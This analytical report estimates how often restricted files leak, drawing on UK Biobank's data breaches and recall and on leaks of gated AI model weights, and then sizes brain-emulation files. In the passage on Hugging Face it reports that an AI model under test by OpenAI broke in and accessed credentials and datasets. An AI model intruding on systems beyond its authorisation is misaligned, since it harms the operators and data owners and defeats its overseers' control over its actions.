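Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants. After the news broke, a second anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells training in medical data analysis. The table shows what UK Biobank had established about these four cases by June.

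| Case | Project the data came from | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Listing for records of all 500,000 participants | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate not registered on the project used a registered colleague's credentials | Hospital banned |
| 2. Listing that mentioned protein measurements | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None yet | First two hospitals banned; letters to the third and its collaborators |
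| 3. Listing with some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account | Hospital banned |
| 4. MUMDATA training materials | Soochow University, from a screenshot | None yet | Demand for removal, deletion and an explanation |

UK Biobank could trace the data because it evidently gives different projects different codes for the same participants. Even a screenshot showing a few codes was enough to identify a project. Like a separate watermark for each customer, the codes identify the project but not the person responsible.

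In the second case, the codes in the seller's screenshot belonged to the Beijing hospital's project. But when the lead researcher there obtained a dataset from the seller, UK Biobank traced that dataset to a different project, in Shanghai. The seller may have had data from both projects, or may have found the screenshot elsewhere.

In the first and third cases, the people blamed were not registered on the projects. Similarly, Mistral had probably never vetted the employee who leaked Miqu. UK Biobank had checked the colleagues who held the accounts, but an account's security depends on how its holder protects the login. It is unclear whether the colleagues lent their credentials or the exporters took them without asking.

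UK Biobank believes that in all three marketplace cases someone altered records on the platform and exported them as a new file. If so, the leaks came through hosted access. A hosted platform can't stop users who break the rules from taking data if it lets them export files unchecked.

This account depends heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which had little chance to verify it. A lead researcher has a reason to blame a student or temporary worker. In the first case, the project had also downloaded data to its own machines in earlier years, so the seller's copy could have come from there. UK Biobank is checking the platform's logs back to mid-2024, though those logs may be incomplete.

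UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought data from these listings. But a contractor working for it obtained an extract from the third seller, and the Beijing researcher obtained a dataset from the second, so the sellers evidently could deliver what they advertised. UK Biobank would probably not hear about an earlier private sale. The committee appointed an independent risk expert, who found that UK Biobank's own controls had not flagged any of the listings. UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email.

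All four cases involve Chinese institutions, but that is weak evidence that researchers in China leak more. UK Biobank found the listings by searching a Chinese marketplace, where sellers from other countries would be unlikely to advertise. Rocher and Morley also note that about one in five successful applications had come from China.

There are earlier allegations of deliberate misuse. In 2024 The Guardian reported that a group promoting racist pseudoscience had been filmed claiming to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank has rejected the claim, and the committee's list of cases doesn't include it. There is no file to trace, so the claim should not count as a confirmed leak.

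### Closing the platform and recalling the files

On 20 April UK Biobank asked the British government for help with Alibaba, which removed the listings and began automatically blocking new ones. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank suspended the platform for everyone. It told researchers to expect access again in early May, but the suspension lasted much longer. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and delays to funded projects.

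The main fix is an airlock, a checkpoint that inspects every file before it leaves the platform. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand at its usual scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to start with a small manual system and add an automated one in 2027. The automated system will need to check AI model weights as well as tables, because weights could also leak the data. The committee warned that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them when prompted.

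An airlock does not affect files that researchers have already downloaded. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026), published in *BioWorld* in June, describes the attempt to get these back. A recall means asking institutions to delete their copies and confirm the deletion. About 700 institutions whose contracts had expired had not confirmed deletion, though some may have deleted the files and forgotten to confirm it. About 200 others had permission to keep downloaded data as exceptions to the 2024 rule.

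UK Biobank has some leverage that Meta lacked. Collins writes in *UKB-RAP*, an announcement of plans to reopen the platform, that researchers will regain access only if they and their institutions have met all their obligations, including deleting the data for projects that have ended. This gives institutions that want to keep using the data a reason to cooperate, but those that have finished their research have much less to lose. The contract also lets UK Biobank audit deletions, though an auditor is unlikely to find a copy on an old laptop.

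Collins had planned to begin reopening the platform in September, but on 14 September a researcher was still asking for permission to work on it without downloading anything. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depended on outside security experts, the government bodies that supply health records, and each institution's compliance. On 22 October, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform was secure. The government and the data suppliers had yet to approve the reopening.

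The University of Manchester's notice for a 16 December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, describes the dataset as reopening in stages. UK Biobank does not appear to have published how many of the 700 institutions have confirmed deletion or what any audits found, so the success of the recall is unknown.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that review before access is not enough and that oversight should continue for as long as anyone holds the data. UK Biobank already required annual reports, but these relied on institutions' own declarations. A hospital that didn't know about a borrowed password could honestly declare that only registered people had access. Continued oversight would have needed an independent check, such as a closer look at unusual exports. The company running the platform reported suspicious activity to UK Biobank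 only after it had happened.

### How closely health records resemble emulations

A laboratory sharing a brain emulation would probably use arrangements closer to UK Biobank's than to those of any AI developer discussed so far. UK Biobank's recipients are mainly scientists at established institutions, who need continued access and have reputations to protect. Its contract forbids them to pass on the files, it will not release the files publicly, and leaks have led to bans on named hospitals. Given these conditions, researchers should have followed the terms of access more closely here than elsewhere.

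The data also describe real people, as a human emulation would. Participants can withdraw at any time, and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May 2026. Withdrawing stops UK Biobank from using their records in future research, but it can't remove those records from a stranger's copy. Someone who had agreed to an emulation of their brain would face the same problem after a leak.

But people can only read and analyse health records, not run them as a program, which makes the records less tempting to most outsiders. There is no public sign that UK Biobank's tables have attracted anything like the enthusiasm that greeted LLaMA. A runnable emulation would probably attract more attention, so UK Biobank's record may understate the risk that someone would deliberately leak one.

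The UK Biobank record probably overstates the risk of accidental leaks for brain emulations. Researchers keep data tables next to their code, and even a small part of a table can reveal someone's diagnoses. A mammalian emulation would be far too large to upload unnoticed alongside code, since GitHub normally rejects files over 100 megabytes, and a small part of one usually wouldn't run by itself. Researchers could still make other mistakes, such as leaving a cloud storage folder open to the public.

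The two records also differ in what counts as a known leak. UK Biobank searches for its data every day, so it can find an exposed table that no stranger has opened. Leaks of AI models mostly became known because many people were already using the files. Equating each exposed table with the LLaMA leak would therefore make vetted scientists look much worse than they are. But counting only the marketplace cases would omit most of the occasions when strangers could have taken the data.

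## Estimating how often restricted weights leak

UK Biobank searches for exposed copies of its data every day, but nobody does the same for AI models. Estimating a base rate from the known leaks would also require counting the restricted models that haven't leaked.

### Which models count

An estimate of how often restricted weights leak needs a rule for which models to count, and the rule shouldn't depend on whether a model leaked. A reasonable rule is to count a model if its owner gave the weight files to approved outsiders and meant at the time to keep them from everyone else. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu qualify. NovelAI's model doesn't, because Anlatan hadn't given the files to any outsiders.

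Stable Diffusion counts because the rule says "at the time", and its developers restricted it for less than two weeks before releasing it. If the rule required owners to have intended a permanent restriction, it would probably exclude both image models and leave only LLaMA and Miqu.

The rule excludes hosted models, even when unauthorised people use them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training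 start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez did not report that anyone had copied the weights, although the headline calls the incident a leak, so Anthropic could presumably still shut the group out. The incident is better evidence about how hard it is to control who uses a model than about how often weights leak. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 companies, and that the incident "was bound to happen".

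A breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have added several leaks to the count, because the site stores the files for many gated downloads. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that the intruder was an AI model that OpenAI was testing. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The disclosure did not establish whether the intruder had copied any gated weights, since copying a file leaves it unchanged.

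Hugging Face later reconstructed the intruder's actions and concluded that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with cybersecurity tests for AI (summary quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). No gated weights appear to have leaked. If any had, it would have been a leak by intrusion, like NovelAI's.

### Restricted models without a known leak

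The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 is the clearest example of restricted weights that stayed restricted until OpenAI released them. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it worried that people would use the others for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the rest in stages, ending in November with the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

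In the meantime, OpenAI worked with four research organisations: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It gave partners the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. It is unclear how many of the four held the weights. The Texas group planned to study the model's output after further training, which normally requires the weights. Cornell was studying whether generated text could deceive people, which required only the text.

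OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from giving the model to anyone else, required an update every four weeks, and left the partner's liability unlimited. No leak by a partner appears to be on record. But even if all four partners had the files for the whole nine months, that is only three recipient-years (one recipient holding the files for one year is one recipient-year). People who wanted such a model could also make their own. Students in Munich and at Brown University each replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version.

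OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, looks at first like a second example. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced it on 3 May, nine months before LLaMA. Meta (2022) reports that by 26 July more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access, and the company had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries. Staff screened each request by hand before sending a download link, giving priority to applicants with earlier publications, an email address from a university or industry laboratory, and a detailed research plan.

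A Hugging Face user posted a public copy of OPT-175B anyway, after converting the weights to another format. The conversion used about 600 gigabytes of hard disk as extra memory, according to *OPT 175B NumPy*. The file list in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *OPT-175B-NumPy* shows that the upload was already more than a year old in October 2024, and it had six likes. If the files are complete, OPT-175B can't count as a model that stayed restricted.

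It is harder to say whether this was a leak. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) let recipients "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research if they passed on the licence with an attribution notice. The uploader did include a licence file. But the permission was personal to each recipient, and Meta would have had little reason to screen thousands of applicants if any of them could publish the model.

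It is more consistent to judge OPT-175B and LLaMA by the screening than by their licences, and to count both as leaks. Meta used the same wording in both licences, so excluding OPT-175B because of its licence would mean excluding LLaMA too, even though Meta sent takedown notices against copies of LLaMA and called one of them unauthorised.

AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) dates the release of its code and weights to 11 November 2024. The code is public, but researchers must request the weights through Google DeepMind's form, *AlphaFold 3*. Google approves requests at its sole discretion and only for non-commercial work. It forbids recipients to share the weights outside their organisation and puts a unique identifier in each recipient's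 file. Recipients learn about the identifier from the form before they download the weights, so it may also deter leaks.

Google does not appear to have published the number of recipients, which is probably large. Boston University tells researchers who use its computing cluster to each request their own copy, and Monash University gives its users similar instructions in *AlphaFold 3*. The weights are a single file of about one gigabyte, and applicants hear back within hours or days.

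AlphaFold 3's weights may also be public. By September 2026, *LocalFold browser weights*, a Hugging Face page by sokrypton, described one of its folders as containing "DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 parameters" and warned that anyone downloading them accepted DeepMind's terms. The folder's name, "af3-int5", suggests five-bit quantisation. Google may have allowed the upload, in which case nothing leaked. Without Google's permission, it would break the rule that people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. AlphaFold 3 is therefore best left undecided.

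AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model for interpreting DNA, doesn't meet the inclusion rule because a public copy of its weights would not be a leak. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow people who have the weights to pass them on, even publicly, if they attach the terms and meet certain other conditions.

GPT-2 is the only one of these four candidates that fairly clearly did not leak. There must be other such cases. OpenAI has shared the weights of unreleased models with Microsoft, and Mistral has continued to sell models that customers run on their own machines. Companies have little reason to announce such arrangements, so outsiders can't list them all. Some models in this group may also have leaked without anyone noticing, since a copy can circulate privately or attract little attention on a public site.

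### Counting models

The simplest estimate of the leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of qualifying models. Four leaks among four models would give 100 percent, which is far too confident a conclusion from four cases. A standard correction adds half a leak to the number of leaks and one model to the total, as though there had been one more model with an even chance of leaking. With *k* leaks among *n* models, the estimate is

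(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

The table applies this to the four leaks that earlier sections traced to recipients, with different assumptions about how many models qualify.

| Qualifying models | Models that did not leak | Estimated chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 90% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 16 | 21% |
| 100 | 96 | 4% |

The number of leaks is the same in every row. The estimate changes only because of models that attracted no attention, which are the hardest to count.

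Adding OPT-175B as a leak and GPT-2 as a model that did not leak makes five leaks among six models and gives an estimate of 79 percent. AlphaFold 3 would raise this to 81 percent if it leaked and lower it to 69 percent if it didn't. The number of models missing from the list matters more. If 20 models qualify in all and only five leaked, the estimate is 26 percent. The real total is probably more than 20, because companies have been selling weights to business customers since at least 2023, but that is a guess.

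Even with a complete list, this formula would treat sharing GPT-2 with four partners the same as sharing LLaMA with thousands of recipients, although thousands of people have far more opportunities to leak a file.

### Counting recipients and time

A better estimate accounts for how many recipients held the files and for how long. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which a single recipient leaks the files, *N* the number of recipients, and *t* the number of years they hold them. The exposure in recipient-years is *N* × *t*. For example, ten recipients who hold the files for six months have an exposure of five recipient-years.

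If every recipient has the same small chance of leaking the files on any given day, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − exp(−*rNt*),

where exp(−*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. The formula comes from dividing the time into very short intervals, working out the chance that a recipient does not leak the files in one interval, and multiplying these chances together for all the recipients and all the intervals. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches exp(−*rNt*), which is the chance of no leak at all. With a rate of 0.001, 100 recipients and five years, *rNt* is 0.5 and the chance of a leak is 39 percent.

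LLaMA leaked after about seven days, or 0.0192 years. The simplest estimate of *r* is one leak divided by the exposure before the leak, so the estimate depends entirely on how many people had the files.

| Recipients | Recipient-years in seven days | Implied rate *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.052 |
| 4,000 | 77 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 0.0052 |

The New York Times reported 4,000 recipients, which implies that about one recipient in 77 would leak the files each year. If many of those recipients got access only after the leak, the rate for the first week was higher.

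An estimate based on a single leak is also imprecise because, under the formula's assumptions, the first leak among 4,000 recipients could easily come much earlier or later than average. At the 95 percent confidence level, a wait of seven days is compatible with any rate from about 0.0003 to about 0.05.

### Why a known leak gives too high a rate

A more serious fault in the estimate for LLaMA is that people study LLaMA because it leaked. To see how much this can matter, suppose 100 models each go to 1,000 recipients for a year, and the true leak rate is 0.0001 per recipient-year. Each model then has just under a 10 percent chance of leaking during the year, so nine or ten of the 100 probably will.

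Estimating the leak rate from leaked models alone gives a figure 20 times too high, because it ignores the 90 or so models that each went to 1,000 people and didn't leak for a whole year. The leaked models took about half a year to leak on average, which gives one leak per 500 recipient-years, or 0.002 leaks per recipient-year.

The fastest leaks are the most misleading. If one of the 100 models leaks within a week, a study of that model alone will put the rate at 0.052, which is 520 times the true rate. The chance that at least one of the 100 models leaks that quickly is 17 percent.

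The leak rate is the total number of leaks across all qualifying models divided by the total recipient-years, including those without a leak. Enough figures are available to attempt this calculation for four models. The time before OPT-175B leaked has to be given as a range, because the date of its public copy is uncertain. Vice described LLaMA in March 2023 as the first leak of its kind, so OPT-175B had probably gone at least ten months after its announcement without a widely known leak. The copy was online by October 2023, 17 months after the announcement.

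| Model | Recipients | Time until leak or release | Recipient-years | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | About 1,000 | 7 days | 19 | 1 |
| LLaMA | 4,000 | 7 days | 77 | 1 |
| OPT-175B | 668 | 10 to 17 months | 560 to 950 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | At most 4 | 9 months | At most 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | About 660 to 1,050 | 3 |

Three leaks over that exposure give a rate of 0.003 to 0.005, roughly a third of the figure from LLaMA alone. This estimate no longer depends much on how many people had LLaMA in its first week, and the range is the same for 1,000 people as for 4,000. But it depends heavily on OPT-175B, and Meta probably approved more recipients after July 2022, which would make the true rate lower.

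SDXL 0.9 and Miqu are missing because nobody has published how many recipients they had. Both leaked quickly, and Miqu had only a few customers, so they would add two leaks and probably not much exposure. Even if they added no exposure, the rate would rise only to about 0.008.

AlphaFold 3 could have a much larger effect, lowering the estimate. Suppose 5,000 people (an invented number) had held the weights from the release until September 2026. They would add about 9,200 recipient-years, and the combined rate would fall to about 0.0004 if the apparent public copy is a leak and 0.0003 if it is not. Google could therefore improve the estimate more by publishing the number of recipients than by explaining where the copy came from.

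### A rate from UK Biobank

UK Biobank's figures allow a separate estimate that includes projects where nothing went wrong. More than 4,000 projects received downloads, and projects normally last three years, so the exposure was at least about 12,000 project-years. The known takedown notices targeted the repositories of 170 developers. As a rough guide, treating each developer as one leak gives

170 ÷ 12,000 = 0.014 per project-year.

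This is almost the same as the rate for LLaMA with 4,000 recipients, but the agreement is a coincidence. The UK Biobank exposures were mostly accidents with data tables, and their rate is per project. UK Biobank has about seven registered researchers for each project that received downloads, so the rate per person is about 0.002 per year.

The rate for deliberate sales is far lower, at 0.00025 per project-year (three marketplace listings in 12,000 project-years). These listings may not belong in an estimate for gated downloads, because UK Biobank believes the sellers' data came through its hosted platform. Many institutions also kept files after their projects ended, so the true exposure was greater than 12,000 project-years and both rates should be somewhat lower.

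UK Biobank's record is public in such detail in large part because it had leaks, so it is not a random choice of database either. Other health databases may have had fewer leaks, or may have looked for them less.

### Where the assumptions fail

The exposure formula assumes that recipients' leak risks are independent, but often they aren't. Researchers at Boston University and Monash request their own copies of AlphaFold 3 but store them on shared clusters, so one break-in could expose many people's files. Suppose 100 recipients each have a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. If all 100 keep their files on the same server, and the only risk is a break-in there, the chance is 1 percent. Shared risks make the formula's answer too high for a given *r*.

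The leak rate per recipient probably also depends on the number of recipients. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations with possible GPT-2 partners, which OpenAI could manage because it wanted only a few partners. A rate estimated from LLaMA or Stable Diffusion is therefore likely to be too high for a small group whose members the owner knows well.

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Three of the known leaks happened within two weeks of the first downloads, when outsiders were most curious about the models. Applying this early rate to several years could greatly exaggerate the risk. For ten recipients over five years, a constant rate of 0.013 leaks per recipient per year gives a 48 percent chance of a leak. If the rate drops to a tenth of that after the first month, the chance is only 7 percent.

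But old files can still leak. Recipients change jobs, forget what is on their servers and stop worrying about promises they made years ago. UK Biobank found no participant data in public code until ten years after it started sharing files. A model that nobody wants can also become interesting again, for instance if a new program makes it much easier to run.

Unnoticed leaks, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If people notice only half of all leaks, the true rate is twice the measured one. Public torrents of famous models are hard to miss, but a researcher who gives the files to one friend may never be found out. Lindner told Fortune that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China must have done so already. That was speculation, but a government that stole weights would have no reason to publish them.

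Finally, the formula's least realistic assumption is probably that outsiders want every model equally. OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is more than most people could run, unlike the smaller versions of LLaMA. People who can't get AlphaFold 3 can instead use one of the seven published models with the same general design in *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*. When outsiders have good substitutes, recipients have less reason to risk leaking a model for them, so low leak rates for GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 would be weak evidence about a file that has no substitute.

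### The choice of reference class

All of these adjustments raise an older problem in probability theory. Any case belongs to many reference classes, each with its own base rate, and the statistics alone don't determine which class to use. An insurer can place a 40-year-old cyclist among 40-year-olds, among cyclists, or among 40-year-old cyclists, and each group has a different death rate.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this difficulty affects everyone, not only people who define probability as a frequency. In his view, the other leading interpretations of probability either have a version of the same problem or avoid it by giving up any useful guidance on what to expect. He suggested treating probabilities as conditional from the start, so that the question is always how likely something is given certain facts.

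A valuable file that its owner gives to 20 vetted scientists and never plans to publish fits three reference classes. The first is gated AI models, most of which leaked among the known cases. The second is research data that vetted scientists hold under contract, where accidental exposures were far more common than sales. The third is files that only a few organisations received, including GPT-2, which did not leak, and Miqu, which did.

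A reference class gets smaller with every detail added to make it resemble the new case. A class containing only GPT-2 has no leaks among one model, and the formula for counting models then gives (0 + 0.5) / (1 + 1), or 25 percent. Nearly all of that number comes from the correction. A wider class has more data but includes cases that differ in important ways, so choosing a class takes judgement as well as arithmetic.

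Some conclusions don't depend much on that judgement. The table gives the chance of at least one leak in a year for three rates from the estimates above. The lowest is close to the rate of UK Biobank's marketplace listings, the middle one comes from combining the AI models that have usable figures, and the highest comes from LLaMA alone.

| Rate per recipient-year | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 4,000 recipients |
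|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.3% | 3% | 70% |
| 0.004 | 4% | 33% | Over 99% |
| 0.013 | 12% | 73% | Over 99% |

A file shared with 4,000 recipients is likely to leak within a year at any of these rates. For a file shared with only ten, the highest estimate of that risk is about 40 times the lowest, so the owner has to judge which past cases the file most resembles, especially in how badly outsiders will want it.

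## Whether a leaked emulation could be copied and run

OPT-175B was too big for most people to run, and a brain emulation could be much larger. If outsiders couldn't move the files or afford the machines to run them, a leak would do little harm. How much protection size gives depends on which files leak, because the images of a mouse's brain would be about 200,000 times larger than the smallest model researchers could build from them.

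### How large the brain images are

Researchers at Google and Harvard imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data (Marini, 2024, *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*). A cubic millimetre of mouse brain produced 1.6 petabytes, according to a New York Times article quoted in Human Progress' *An advance in brain research that was once considered impossible*.

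Published estimates of the data size of a whole mouse brain differ by a factor of up to 50. Marini gives 20 to 30 petabytes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the report on the field, gives about 500 petabytes. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) gives roughly one exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes.

The lowest estimate is almost certainly a mistake. A mouse's brain has a volume of 420 to 500 cubic millimetres, so at 1.6 petabytes per cubic millimetre the total would be 670 to 800 petabytes. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023), published the year before Marini's article, gives 25 petabytes for the hippocampal region alone, which is 2 to 3 percent of the brain. Marini seems to have applied that figure to the whole brain. Januszewski also wrote that a stack of phones holding the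 hippocampal data would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and one holding the whole brain's data would be as tall as Mount Everest. Everest is about 20 times taller, which implies about 500 petabytes for the whole brain.

The other two estimates differ only by a factor of two, and different assumptions about the images can easily explain this. If each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is 10 nanometres across, 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, which take up half an exabyte at one byte per voxel and one exabyte at two.

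Images of one human brain would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's digital storage in 2025, so the images would fill 6 to 9 percent of it.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons, which would reduce half an exabyte to about 4 petabytes. Storage costs give laboratories a strong reason to use a method like this. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, estimates that keeping one mouse's raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, and expects laboratories to reduce the image data as they collect it. The owner of a mouse emulation may therefore never have a full set of raw images that could leak.

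### The smallest file that would run

The simplest way to store a connectome with its connection strengths is a list with one row per connection. Each row has the connection's strength and the addresses of the sending and receiving neurons. At four bytes per number, a row takes 12 bytes. The last column of the table uses a download speed of 220 megabytes a second, the fastest Shawn Presser reached when downloading LLaMA from Meta's server.

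| Brain | Connections | File size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 50 million | 0.6 gigabytes | 3 seconds |
| Mouse | About 220 billion | 2.6 terabytes | 3.3 hours |
| Human | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1.2 to 12 petabytes | 63 to 630 days |

The mouse file is about 11 times the size of the four LLaMA versions together, and it would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

A four-byte address can distinguish about 4.3 billion neurons, enough for a mouse's 70 million but not a human's 86 billion. Five-byte addresses would cover a human brain, and with a two-byte strength the row would still take 12 bytes.

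These sizes cover only the wiring and the strengths of the connections. The simulation code is small by comparison. The settings for each neuron also add little if the neurons are simple, because a mouse has about 3,000 synapses for every neuron.

### Checking the synapse counts

The mouse figure comes from multiplying about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre by a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, both from Zanichelli and colleagues. The density is close to that of the largest mapped piece of mouse cortex, where software detected 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre, though one region may not represent the whole brain.

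*A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* uses a higher density, 720 million synapses per cubic millimetre, and estimates 89 billion synapses in the neocortex. If the whole brain has 220 billion, about 130 billion are outside the neocortex, which is plausible because the rest of the brain has more than twice the neocortex's volume. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the density in the cortex at nearly a billion per cubic millimetre. At that density, the entire brain would have 420 billion synapses and the file would be 5 terabytes. This is probably too high, since much of the brain is white matter with few synapses, but even a 5-terabyte file would fit on one disk.

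The human synapse count is much less certain. Marini gives more than 100 trillion (10¹⁴), while Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap assumed 10¹⁵ connections. Some of the disagreement may come from how people count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but if it includes only one kind, halving makes the total half what it should be.

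A pair of neurons can also share several synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a neuron with 10,000 synapses may connect to only a few thousand other neurons. Combining all the synapses between a pair into one row could therefore make the file several times smaller. This works if the model treats each neuron as a single point, but a model that includes the neuron's branches also needs the position of each synapse on them.

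### More detail and a saved running state

The 2008 roadmap estimated how much storage and computing a human emulation would need at different levels of biological detail. It also estimated that a mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, and the last column here is calculated from that ratio.

| What the emulation tracks | Human storage | Human computing, operations per second | Mouse storage |
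|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 8 terabytes |
| The electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 10 terabytes |
| Also the levels of small molecules in each section | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ | 1 petabyte |
| Also the levels of proteins | 10 exabytes | 10²⁶ | 10 petabytes |
| Also the states and locations of groups of proteins | 1 zettabyte | 10³⁰ | 1 exabyte |

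The first row is close to the 12-byte calculation because the roadmap allowed 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections. The second row needs only a quarter more storage than the first but 10,000 times as much computing. Adding chemistry makes the file at least 100 times larger, so a mouse emulation that tracked small molecules would take about 53 days to copy at 220 megabytes a second.

Nobody knows which row of the table a faithful emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation was possible before mid-century if electrical models were enough. If emulation needs more detail than that, file size would make copying much harder than the 12-byte calculation suggests.

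Zanichelli and colleagues cite the roadmap's highest storage figure, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, which appears to be an arithmetic slip in the roadmap. For that figure, the roadmap assumes 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ sections per neuron and 14 one-byte values per section. Multiplying these gives 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes, which is 100 billion times smaller and close to the figure in the second row of the table.

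Including a saved running state would make any of these files larger. In their web summary, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that all the values that change while an emulation runs would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for a mouse and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human. Saving those values once would bring the minimal mouse file to between 3.6 and 4.6 terabytes. An emulation that formed lasting memories would need more, because these estimates leave out long-term changes in the synapses. However, a leaker could omit the saved state and let others start the emulation from rest.

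### Who could run one

Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that consumer gaming hardware is already powerful enough to simulate every neuron in a fly's brain, although no complete fly emulation exists yet. He estimates that a mouse emulation with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics chips. That fits the memory estimate, since 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 1.6 terabytes.

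In March 2023, one LLaMA user was renting a chip for $1.50 an hour. At that price, 20 chips would cost $30 an hour, so most universities and companies could afford to run the mouse emulation continuously, and many hobbyists could pay for an afternoon. Someone willing to run it slower than real time could use slower processors, but would still need enough memory for the whole brain.

Schons estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 chips, which at the same price would cost $30,000 an hour, or about $260 million a year. Few organisations have machines on this scale, and most of those that do are governments or large technology companies. Zanichelli and colleagues give two examples: the supercomputer El Capitan, which has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and xAI's Colossus, which was built with 100,000 chips and would hold 8 petabytes at 80 gigabytes per chip.

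In the closest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation was not an emulation of any particular person.

Faster processors alone won't let most people run a human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of moving data in and out of memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, processors become 243 times faster over ten years, but the links become only about five times faster. Brain simulations depend heavily on those links because neurons on different chips constantly signal to one another.

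Better software may help sooner. Most simulations update every synapse at every time step, typically every tenth of a millisecond, although most synapses are idle at any moment. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computing by a factor of a hundred or more, though it does not reduce the memory needed. Some specialised machines already work this way, including Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, which can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is many more neurons than a mouse has, and over half as many synapses.

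The price of memory may therefore determine when more people can run a human emulation. The 2008 roadmap estimated that the amount of memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years. A human emulation needs roughly 1,000 times as much memory as a mouse emulation. At that pace, the memory for a human emulation would cost about as much in 14 years as the memory for a mouse emulation costs today.

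That pace now looks too optimistic. The roadmap projected that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes of memory by 2019. The supercomputer El Capitan had less memory than that in 2024, and supercomputers of its kind typically cost about $600 million, although that price also covers processors and much else. If memory gets cheaper at half the roadmap's pace, the wait will be about 29 years.

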